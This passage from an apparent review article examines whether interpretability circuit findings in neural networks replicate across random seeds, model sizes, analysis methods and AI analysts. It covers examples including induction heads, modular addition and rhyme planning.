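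Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining variation as redundancy in the network. Some of the variation came from using too few images, since the overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128. The network could still be redundant, because with more images the method may choose the same one of two equally good routes every time. High overlap therefore shows that the analysis is repeatable without showing that the circuit is the only one that works.

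### Keeping only the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding algorithm 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of a dataset. For image networks, they leave out each image with a probability of 60% and keep a component only if they are confident that more than 95% of such runs would include it.

This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that someone replaces one image in the dataset. That image is missing from 60% of the random subsets, and the results for those subsets cannot change. A component's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, so most runs still include it. If someone replaces two images, only 36% of the subsets are certain to be unaffected, and the majority could be lost. In general, for a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the guarantee covers

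r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes, rounded down. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95, r is 59, but each run then sees an average of only one prompt out of 100.

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as provably unchanged, but they prove only that the result of the majority vote is unchanged. A component whose inclusion rate fell to 55% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so it would drop out of a circuit recomputed on the new dataset.

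They also report that certified circuits converge across random seeds. Much of this agreement follows from averaging over 1,000 runs, which reduces the sampling error in an inclusion rate of 95% to about 0.7 percentage points. A new seed should therefore affect only components close to the threshold.

The certified circuits were also smaller and more accurate. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they correctly classified 95% of ImageNet images, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and used about half as many components. But each circuit's score comes only from images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%, so these scores are weak evidence that the circuit captures how the full network distinguishes between classes.

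### Choosing random heads for comparison

To show that a circuit matters, researchers often remove it and compare the damage with that from removing random components. The choice of random components is another source of variation. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares each group of attention heads with a control group that has the same number of heads in each layer but none in common. Accuracy in this test is the percentage of cases in which the correct next token is the model's first choice or, in a more lenient version, among its first five.

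In a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, removing four selected heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect, which is good evidence that the selected heads in particular mattered.

A single control group can be misleading. Pythia-1B has eight heads in each layer, so a circuit with one head in each of three layers has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible control groups. If another head in one of those layers strongly affects the task, one in seven of those groups will include it.

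Pythia-1B's low baseline adds to the difficulty. The intact model scored only 4.05% (81 of 2,000) on artificial sequences that test for induction. Removing heads can lower this score by at most about 4 percentage points but could raise it by much more, so one unusual control group could distort the comparison.

Xu recommends at least five random groups when the control has a large or counterintuitive effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a small effect in one random group does not show that others would have small effects. Reporting the average and range over several groups would be safer.

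### Does low overlap mean a different mechanism?

Low overlap between two circuits can mean that the network performs the task in two different ways. It can also mean that the analysis found different edges of the same mechanism, because of noise or because several edges can do the same job. Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with several equally valid circuits but does not prove that they exist, since more data or a more accurate method might remove some of the variation.

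Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their methods could recognize a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorized answer. They used six models in which removing the later attention heads damaged only copying and removing the later MLP layers damaged only recall.

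| | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |
| Word frequencies, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The last column shows how much a condition's edges help on the other conditions, as a share of how much they help on their own. With two rules, the overlap between conditions was far below the overlap within each, and the edges for one rule were useless for the other, so the low overlap did reflect different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between conditions was also low, but the overlap within a condition was almost as low, and the edges worked on nearly all conditions.

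Interpreting an overlap of 0.37 therefore requires comparing it with the overlap between repeated runs under the same condition and testing each circuit on the other condition's examples. Even if both circuits pass, the network could contain two separate routes that can each do the whole task. Removing one circuit and checking whether the rest of the network still works would test for this. In the copying experiment, removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so the edges outside each circuit did not contain a complete second route.

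## Do the same circuits reappear in a retrained transformer?

Researchers can compare circuits from one network by counting shared edges. Retraining changes which numbered head does what, so they need another standard for deciding whether circuits from two training runs are the same.

### Five ways to correspond

Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in different networks can correspond, using induction heads as an example. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at the position of "Smith" that the preceding token was "Mary". At the second "Mary", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Smith" and predicts that "Smith" will come next.

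| What corresponds | What it would mean for induction heads |
|---|---|
| Function | Both networks have heads that predict the token that followed last time |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Time of appearance | The heads form after a similar amount of training |
| Relation to other components | The heads read from previous-token heads in earlier layers |
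| Place in weight space | The heads' weights occupy the same region or form the same structure |

According to Trott, induction heads in different models correspond in the first four ways, though their positions match only in relative depth. The fourth adds little independent evidence, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head by definition. Two circuits don't have to match in timing or position to count as the same, but a match makes it more plausible that they are.

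### Fifty runs of Pythia

Testing these correspondences requires several networks that differ only in their seeds. The original Pythia suite had one training run per size, so researchers could not use it to tell which findings were specific to that run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), bringing the total at those sizes to 50.

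The new runs use the same code, settings and documents as the originals. The seed changes the starting weights and the contents of the training batches. The software shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, so the cuts also fall in different places in each run. A difference between two runs could therefore come from the starting weights or from the data order.

Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

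κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. On tasks like these, some differences between the runs' circuits would be unsurprising.

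The 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4 were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their final accuracy on at least one task was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A researcher who had only one of these runs could not tell that it was unusual.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott used these runs to study previous-token heads. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head directs from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

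R = (1/(n − 1)) × the sum of A(i, i − 1) for i = 2 to n.

Trott measured how strongly each head attends to the previous token, with a score of 1 for a head that always does. The measurements cover nine runs at each of four model sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), at 16 checkpoints, on sentences from ten English stories.

The heads appeared at about the same time in every run. The highest score in each network began to rise sharply between steps 512 and 2,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The curves of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average when the models were the same size and at 0.95 when they were not. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

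These figures are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because all the curves start low and end high and would correlate strongly even if their timing differed somewhat. The suite also has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so Trott could not have distinguished a head that formed at step 1,100 from one that formed at step 1,900. Still, there is good evidence that the heads form early in training, within a fairly narrow window.

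Position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across all sizes, later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average, with some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott instead divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the results for position changed qualitatively, but those for timing did not.

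Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split between layers 3 and 4 in a study of ambiguous words such as "lamb", which the preceding word marks as food in "marinated lamb" and as an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured each head's attention from the ambiguous word to the word before it, and how well the model's internal representations of ambiguous words predicted people's judgments of their meaning. In all nine new runs of Pythia-14M, both measures changed most sharply early in training, at similar checkpoints. The most attentive head was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

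Pythia-14M has six layers of four heads. If every layer were equally likely, the chance of all nine runs using the same two neighboring layers would be about 1 in 4,000. Training therefore narrows down the layer but doesn't fully determine it. For a head in layer 3, the corresponding head in another run has about a 1 in 2 chance of being in the same layer and, if it is, a 1 in 4 chance of having the same number. A claim about "head 2 of layer 3" would hold in only about one other run in eight.

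The two studies are not independent, because they used the same runs and may have found the same heads. The clarifying word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would also score highly. In the original run of Pythia-14M, the strongest head directed 76% of its attention from the ambiguous word to the clarifying one. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", that head attended mainly to "of", but another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

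Removing these two heads from the original run damaged the model's performance more than removing two other heads from the same layer. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test on the new runs, so the agreement across seeds covers only attention patterns and timing. It is still unclear whether the heads have the same effect in every run.

### Why head numbers sometimes match

Induction heads also change their numbers after retraining. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, list the heads with known roles in four runs of a small transformer with two layers of eight heads. (A current-token head attends to the token it is processing.) Both layers and heads count from 0, so 1:6 is head 6 of the second layer:

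| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Some head numbers recur, such as 1:6 in runs 1 and 3. Across the six pairs of runs, heads with the same role share a number four times, which is also the expected count if the numbers within each layer were random. The number of heads in each role also varies between runs, so a claim that the network has exactly two induction heads would be false in half of them.

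The layers match perfectly, but they have to in a two-layer network, because an induction head has to read the output of a previous-token head and so must be in the second layer.

Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' broader organization. For each token in a text, they estimated how changes to each head's weights would affect its prediction, then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar results together. In all four runs, word endings, numbers and repeated phrases occupied corresponding regions. The comparison is mostly visual, and the mapping method can distort distances. But within each run, the same induction-related heads stood out in a separate numerical analysis. How the network performs induction therefore seems more stable than which heads it uses.

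Head numbers can persist when networks share part of their training history. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained a "donor" network, kept its body and trained it further with three seeds. Each seed changed the data order, the tokenizer and the starting embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). When the donor had learned an induction circuit from English text, the sets of induction heads in the three resulting networks had Jaccard scores of 0.83 to 0.87, and the heads they shared were exactly the donor's.

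When the donor was trained on artificial bracket sequences and had no induction circuit, each network formed new induction heads. Across the three networks, these appeared in 19 of the 144 heads. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the matching head numbers came from the inherited weights. A finding about a numbered head may therefore carry over to a fine-tuned copy of the model.

The way the parts of an induction circuit work together seems more consistent across training runs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that its main results about the parts of the circuit held across five sets of starting weights. Changing only the data order made little or no difference.

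### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Studies of known head types don't show how many of a network's heads have counterparts in another run. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of 24 small architectures and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 Small, about 1,200 networks. They compared heads by attention patterns, which have the same coordinates in every network because they refer to positions in the text.

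Each head in one network was matched to the head in the same layer of another network with the most similar pattern, measured by cosine similarity and averaged over 100 prompts. The head's stability was the average similarity of its matches across all the other networks. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models.

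Unrelated heads can have similar patterns, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads reappeared. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token must have the same pattern for the first two tokens, since the first token can only attend to itself and the second token's predecessor is the first. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is 2/n, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts became longer, perhaps partly because this forced agreement counts for less in a longer prompt.

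They also found that heads in the same layer resembled each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. A head in an early layer could therefore closely match one in another network simply because many heads in early layers are alike. Subtracting the similarity between different heads of the same network would give a fairer comparison between layers.

Adding weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights at every training step, made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLP layers, but barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train models with the same architecture that predict text about equally well, and still get different answers about how well circuits replicate if only one used weight decay.

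Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. This would make sense if different heads can supply the same information. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity score for the residual stream, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

### When heads change but the algorithm stays

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied how circuits change during one training run and differ across model sizes. They found circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

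Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's performance stayed stable during these changes.

For the task with names, Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm stayed the same. At the end of training, the circuit had three steps:

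1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. The last group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of "John".

At many checkpoints, the researchers identified the heads that currently had each role and removed their contribution to the next step in the circuit. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing every component that could have contributed to that step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed in any of the models, which ranged from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

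The main steps also recurred across model sizes, with small differences. Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Heads of the same type can have opposite effects in different model families. Heads that lower the scores of repeated words improve Pythia's performance on this task, but they harmed performance in the circuit earlier researchers found in GPT-2.

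This study does not test retraining with a new seed, and persistence within one run is an easier test to pass. The comparison between sizes is more informative because each size started from different random weights. But all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and each size had only one run. Repeating the analysis on the PolyPythias runs would directly test the effect of the seed for models of up to 410M parameters.

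Tigges and colleagues also warn that their tasks are simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and the paper's results may not hold for those tasks.

### Different solutions to small tasks

Small networks provide the clearest cases in which retraining changes more than the numbering of the heads. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two. In modular addition, networks with different starting weights can learn qualitatively different circuits, such as those in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The second case is a 2023 study by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues of finite groups, which are sets of operations such as all the ways to shuffle five cards. Networks were trained to find the single operation with the same effect as two in a row, and those with different starting weights did not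 develop similar representations and circuits.

Two networks that both do modular addition by adding angles can still use different angles for the same number. On a 12-hour clock, a network can represent the number a by the angle 30° × k × a, where k is 1, 5, 7 or 11. In a network with k = 1, the numbers 8 and 6 become 240° and 180°. Their sum is 420°, or 60° after a full turn, which represents 2. In a network with k = 5, they become 120° and 180°, and their sum, 300°, also represents 2. A researcher who looked for the first network's representation of 8 in the second would not find it. Nothing in the task favors one value of k, so the choice can depend on the random seed.

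The clock and pizza methods differ in a more basic way, because they combine the angles through different operations. Let α and β be the angles for the two numbers. The clock method multiplies their coordinates to obtain those of the sum, for example

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

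The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the angles, but its distance from the center depends on their difference. For 8 and 3 with k = 1, the angles are 150° apart and the distance is only 0.26, so the signal is weak. With k = 5, they are 30° apart and the distance is 0.97. A pizza network can therefore compensate for weak signals by using several values of k. Researchers can distinguish the two methods by checking whether signal strength depends on the difference between the inputs.

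Even so, both methods fit the more abstract description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports another change in small networks trained to process nested brackets. A network trained with one additional seed reached similar accuracy on brackets that were far apart, but its specialized attention was in the first layer instead of the second. This difference affects what the heads can compute, because heads in the first layer cannot use the results of earlier attention. The paper does not establish how many different solutions the task allows.

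### Testing for a shared algorithm

In these small networks, researchers could compare the algorithms because they had already worked them out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test, called Congruity, that does not require knowing the algorithms first. The test is based on the idea that two networks' interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one interpretation also implements the other.

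The researchers first find each network's circuit for a task. They then create variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Next, they check whether network A's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of network B, where two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. They repeat the comparison starting from B. If A and B share an algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

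1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the network's own variant was closer. In ten rounds, 10 wins out of 20 give a score of 1, 15 wins give 0.5, and 20 wins give 0.

To check the test, the researchers wrote six programs that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. The researchers built each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore distinguish broad differences in method from smaller ones, at least for this task.

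On the task with two names, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

The test has not yet settled whether the same circuits reappear across seeds, because the researchers compared model families and sizes. It also depends on finding the circuit first, and circuit discovery gives variable results. A variant also keeps most of the original network's weights, so it might stay closer to the original than any retrained network could, even one with the same algorithm. The high scores between Pythia models of different sizes suggest that this is not always a problem. Comparing several PolyPythias runs of the same size would be a more direct check.

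### A comparison of six larger models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, looked for a shared circuit in six larger models, four of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then patched one head at a time. A score of 0 means that patching a head had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. The relative depths below are the layer number divided by the number of layers:

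| Model | Layer of strongest head | Relative depth | Highest score | Second-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads create a "greater than" signal. In Llama and Gemma, they found the signal in the residual stream before the strongest head. They infer that these models spread the computation over many components, and that models can perform similarly without sharing a mechanism.

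The scores support this conclusion for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head scored 2.6 times as high as its second strongest, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. The case for a difference between Llama and Qwen therefore depends on where the signal first appears. The researchers located it by plotting the two directions in which the activations varied most. This plot would miss a weaker signal in another direction, so the Qwen models might also contain the signal before their strongest heads. A classifier trained on the full activations would be a better test.

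The Llama and Gemma models were also instruction-tuned, and the three families differ in architecture and training data. Any of these differences could explain the results. The study included only one trained network of each kind, so it does not show whether a retrained Qwen model would develop the same circuit.

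## What have recent attempts to replicate language-model findings shown?

Replications start from a published claim, whereas the seed studies compare newly trained networks with one another. Recent replications on language models have changed the method of analysis, the model, or the AI system that does the analyzing. One group also had an AI agent rerun 30 interpretability projects using the projects' own code.

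### Two accounts of "greater than" in GPT-2

Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this behavior to particular neurons in the MLP layers. Together, these neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, looks for this mechanism in the same model using circuit tracing, a newer method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. Circuit tracing describes the MLP layers using the features of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. The transcoder reads each MLP layer's input and predicts the output of that layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features. Its token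 accuracy was 59%, similar to Anthropic's results, so it captures the MLP layers only partly.

Goodfire traced which features contributed to the prediction for the 1711 prompt, and kept the 16 strongest for each of the ten most likely continuations. It then measured how much each feature raised or lowered every possible year. For a neuron with activation a and output vector w, the contribution to the logit of year t is a(w · uₜ), where uₜ is that year's column of the unembedding matrix. A transcoder feature writes a separate vector, d₁ to dₙ, to each layer it affects, so its contribution is

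a(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · uₜ.

Repeating this for about 100 starting years gave a grid for each feature, which Goodfire compared with the published grids for three of the neurons:

| Component | Starting years with an effect | Predicted years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 neurons | Most | Those after the starting year |
| Feature 425104 | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, most strongly above 60 |
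| Feature 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Feature 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Feature 402486 | Below 27 | Low years, whatever the starting year |
| Feature 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The general pattern was replicated, since the most influential features promote high years and suppress low ones. But the two methods break the computation down differently. Feature 425104 would promote 62 even when the starting year is 90, and feature 349410 looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. The feature for even years has no clear counterpart among the 2023 neurons. It also activates on words that come before an opposite, such as the "and" in "pros and cons".

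Retraining cannot explain these differences, because the weights are the same. Both accounts could be correct, since many narrow features can add up to the same function as a few broad neurons. But Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt, which favors narrow features that respond to that prompt. For example, a search based on 1711 can find a feature that responds only to 11 but will miss one that responds only to 54. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, and Goodfire acknowledges that doing the same might give a cleaner circuit.

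The features' roles are also less certain than the neurons'. In ordinary text, feature 425104 activates most strongly just before the largest year in a list, which suggests that it compares years, but its grid hardly depends on the starting year. Goodfire could not explain this conflict, which may arise because the grid leaves out each feature's interactions with others. Circuit tracing found relevant features without the laborious interventions of the 2023 study, which Goodfire counts as an advantage, but without interventions these features are only candidates for the mechanism.

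### The rhyme-planning curve without its mechanism

Jacopin's study of rhyme planning used a different model, transcoder and method of finding features from Anthropic's original work. In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", but the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a planned-word feature made 70% of the lines end with the chosen word.

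In the open models, the effect of the intervention also spikes at a single position, but at the end of the prompt. Jacopin examined 444 combinations of a prompt and a new rhyme across three transcoders. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 the effect peaked at the last token. Features that anticipated the rhyme were not concentrated at the line break either.

The spike at the last token is weak evidence of planning, because random features produced one too. In 25 of 30 trials, a random feature had its largest effect on the word it most promotes at that token, which most directly influences the next word. The rhyme features had much larger effects in some cases, raising the probability of the new word to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B, while no random feature raised its word above about 0.003. In the other five combinations of model, transcoder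 and rhyme, the new word's probability stayed below 0.01, too low to change the text noticeably.

The original study does not document how strongly the researchers pushed the features, so Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100. The best was 25 for Gemma and Llama but 1 for one of the Qwen tests, where larger values steadily weakened the effect. Testing only one strength could easily have produced a much smaller effect. But none of the eight strengths worked at the line break, so the missing value alone is unlikely to explain why Jacopin did not reproduce the planning site.

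The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen test, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme increased the word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold. The larger increase still only raised the probability from 0.00000027 to 0.009, so Jacopin recommends reporting probabilities as well as ratios.

Anthropic's researchers found their features by working backwards from a completed line to the features that contributed to it, which can identify a feature that is active at the line break, long before the rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for tracing contributions through the open transcoders on a consumer graphics card, and instead searched for features whose output directions pointed towards rhyming words. Such features tend to act just before the model produces a word. The ones Jacopin suppressed were not active at the last token, so suppressing them pushed the model away from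 certain words without switching off any existing plan. The search could therefore have missed the planning features.

Two further tests make this explanation less likely. In the first, the prompt ended at a line break, so the model had to write the whole next line. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break in Gemma, it became the first word of 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the "about" of the prompt. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but some of them just repeated the injected word. Among lines without that word, the number fell from 17 to 0.

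The second test used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied the activations at the line break from one poem into the other at every layer. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with patching and 4 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. This is the best evidence that Gemma does not rely on a plan stored at the line break, though the model could still attend to the third line's original last word and choose a rhyme from that.

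Only Gemma rhymed reliably enough for this test. Size could still explain the difference from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin cites a 2026 study by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen that reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found that it was stronger in larger models.

### Replacing the AI system that reads the weights

In another recent replication, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-6 Astra, as the analyst. They gave it the weights of neural networks and asked what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new one should have. They reported successes at all three tasks. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, honnibal (2026) objected that the experiments use different techniques. Astra read the weights directly in some experiments, but wrote Python programs in the one that improved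 a language model.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance, made several attempts per network in most experiments, and included ten untrained networks as controls. Claude recognized all ten as untrained. Kundu also trained new networks for seven of the experiments, so a changed result in any of those seven could be due to the new reader or the new weights.

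Finding induction heads, which these studies call copying heads, was the clearest success on new weights. Claude received only the middle layers of three small transformers trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Roman letters. In all 15 runs, its answers included the head with the highest measured induction score, but for the Python and English models it also listed heads that scored much lower. The top head was in the same layer of every model but had a different head number in each. Kundu's Python model had one copying head above the threshold, while the original study's had three. As in the seed studies, the role recurred more reliably than the head numbers or the count of heads.

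Astra named the training language correctly in all six attempts, but this result did not replicate with Claude, which answered "English" every time and was right in only 5 of 15 attempts. Claude had measured that the Python model used more distinct characters than the other two models, but discounted this evidence.

Astra correctly identified all four games from the networks that play them, while Claude identified three of the four, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts. Differences in the networks' inputs may explain part of the gap. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the original networks took labeled grids as input, so three lines of Python can turn their first-layer weights into a recognizable map of the game. Kundu's networks received 128 bytes of a game console's memory, which have no such layout. Claude recognized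 some games partly by recalling published lists of what each byte means.

Testing the reader separately requires giving the original networks to another model. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) did this informally with one of the original examples. Qwen, a smaller open model, could also interpret the weights, so the ability is not unique to Astra.

One result was better than the original. Both studies fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to agree with whatever the user suggests. Astra failed in four attempts to pick out the agreeable model from the weights alone, while Claude succeeded in all six of its attempts. But Kundu gave Claude the embeddings and vocabulary, which may have made the task easier, and the six attempts covered only three pairs of models. When Astra could also see attention patterns, it identified head 2 of layer 10. The same head showed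 the largest difference in attention to the user's suggestion in one of Kundu's pairs. The match is not surprising, because all these models started from the same weights.

Claude could also repair a network without reusing what the network had learned. Claude made five edits to a network that was supposed to drive a car up a hill, and each raised its success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. However, each edit built a textbook control rule into a few units, which then overrode the learned ones. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that whoever made it understood the original computation in detail.

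### Two repairs for the same language model

Only the eighth experiment used the original network. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, which happened in about 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Both Astra and Claude could run it on practice problems before editing its weights. The results below are for the largest practice budget, 50 runs:

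| | Astra | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Part edited | Outputs of MLP layers 15 and 19 | Final normalization and five tokens' embeddings |
| Weights changed | 131,072 | 6,144 |
| MATH-500 score before | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| MATH-500 score after | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| Answers reaching the limit after | 33.1% | 32.7% |

The improvement in behavior met the criterion for replication that Kundu had set beforehand. In a control with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that clearly helped. This supports Takehi and colleagues' view that the edits remove an obstacle without adding mathematical ability.

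The repairs themselves were different. Astra found a direction that the two MLP layers write when the model is looping, and subtracted it. Claude lowered the scores of the word "Wait", which the looping model keeps repeating, and raised the score of the marker that ends its reasoning. It also multiplied all the logits by 0.68. Temperature, the setting for how random the sampling is, divides the logits, so multiplying them by s at temperature T has the same effect as using temperature T/s:

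softmax(sz/T) = softmax(z/(T/s)).

With T = 0.6 and s = 0.68, the effective temperature is 0.88. The change also strengthens a penalty on words the model has already used. Kundu tested this part of the edit alone and got 20.9%, so it accounts for 14.2 of the 51.4 points gained. The changes to individual tokens added the rest.

The effect of practice also differed. Astra's edits reached only 12.3% with 10 practice runs and 14.1% with 25, while Claude's reached 51.4% with 10. Claude may have had more information, because Kundu's practice tool also returned average activations. Each study made only one attempt at each number of practice runs, so luck could also explain part of the difference.

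Takehi and colleagues describe Astra as finding an issue in the weights that causes the loops. Astra's successful edit shows that subtracting the direction can stop many of them, but not that the direction is the only cause, or even the main one. Claude fixed the same failure by editing a different part of the network. In Kundu's data, the difference between looping and finished answers was almost perpendicular to the directions Claude had edited, so the two repairs are unlikely to be the same change.

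*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports a third solution close to Astra's. A standard optimization method took a few minutes to choose which weights to change and needed only an eighth as many changes. Barry also reports that adding a fixed vector (a steering vector) to the activations does the same job.

### An AI agent reruns thirty projects

These replications each covered one published study. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects using MechEvalAgent, an AI agent they built to check such projects by running their code. Ten were published repositories written by people, including those for ROME and for the universal neurons in GPT-2. An AI research agent produced the other 20, of which half repeated established results and half studied open questions.

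MechEvalAgent first runs the project's code and checks whether it works as described. A fresh session then tries to repeat the experiment from the plan and the code, without access to the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a deviation of up to 5%. MechEvalAgent also checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether a finding holds in at least one new example or model.

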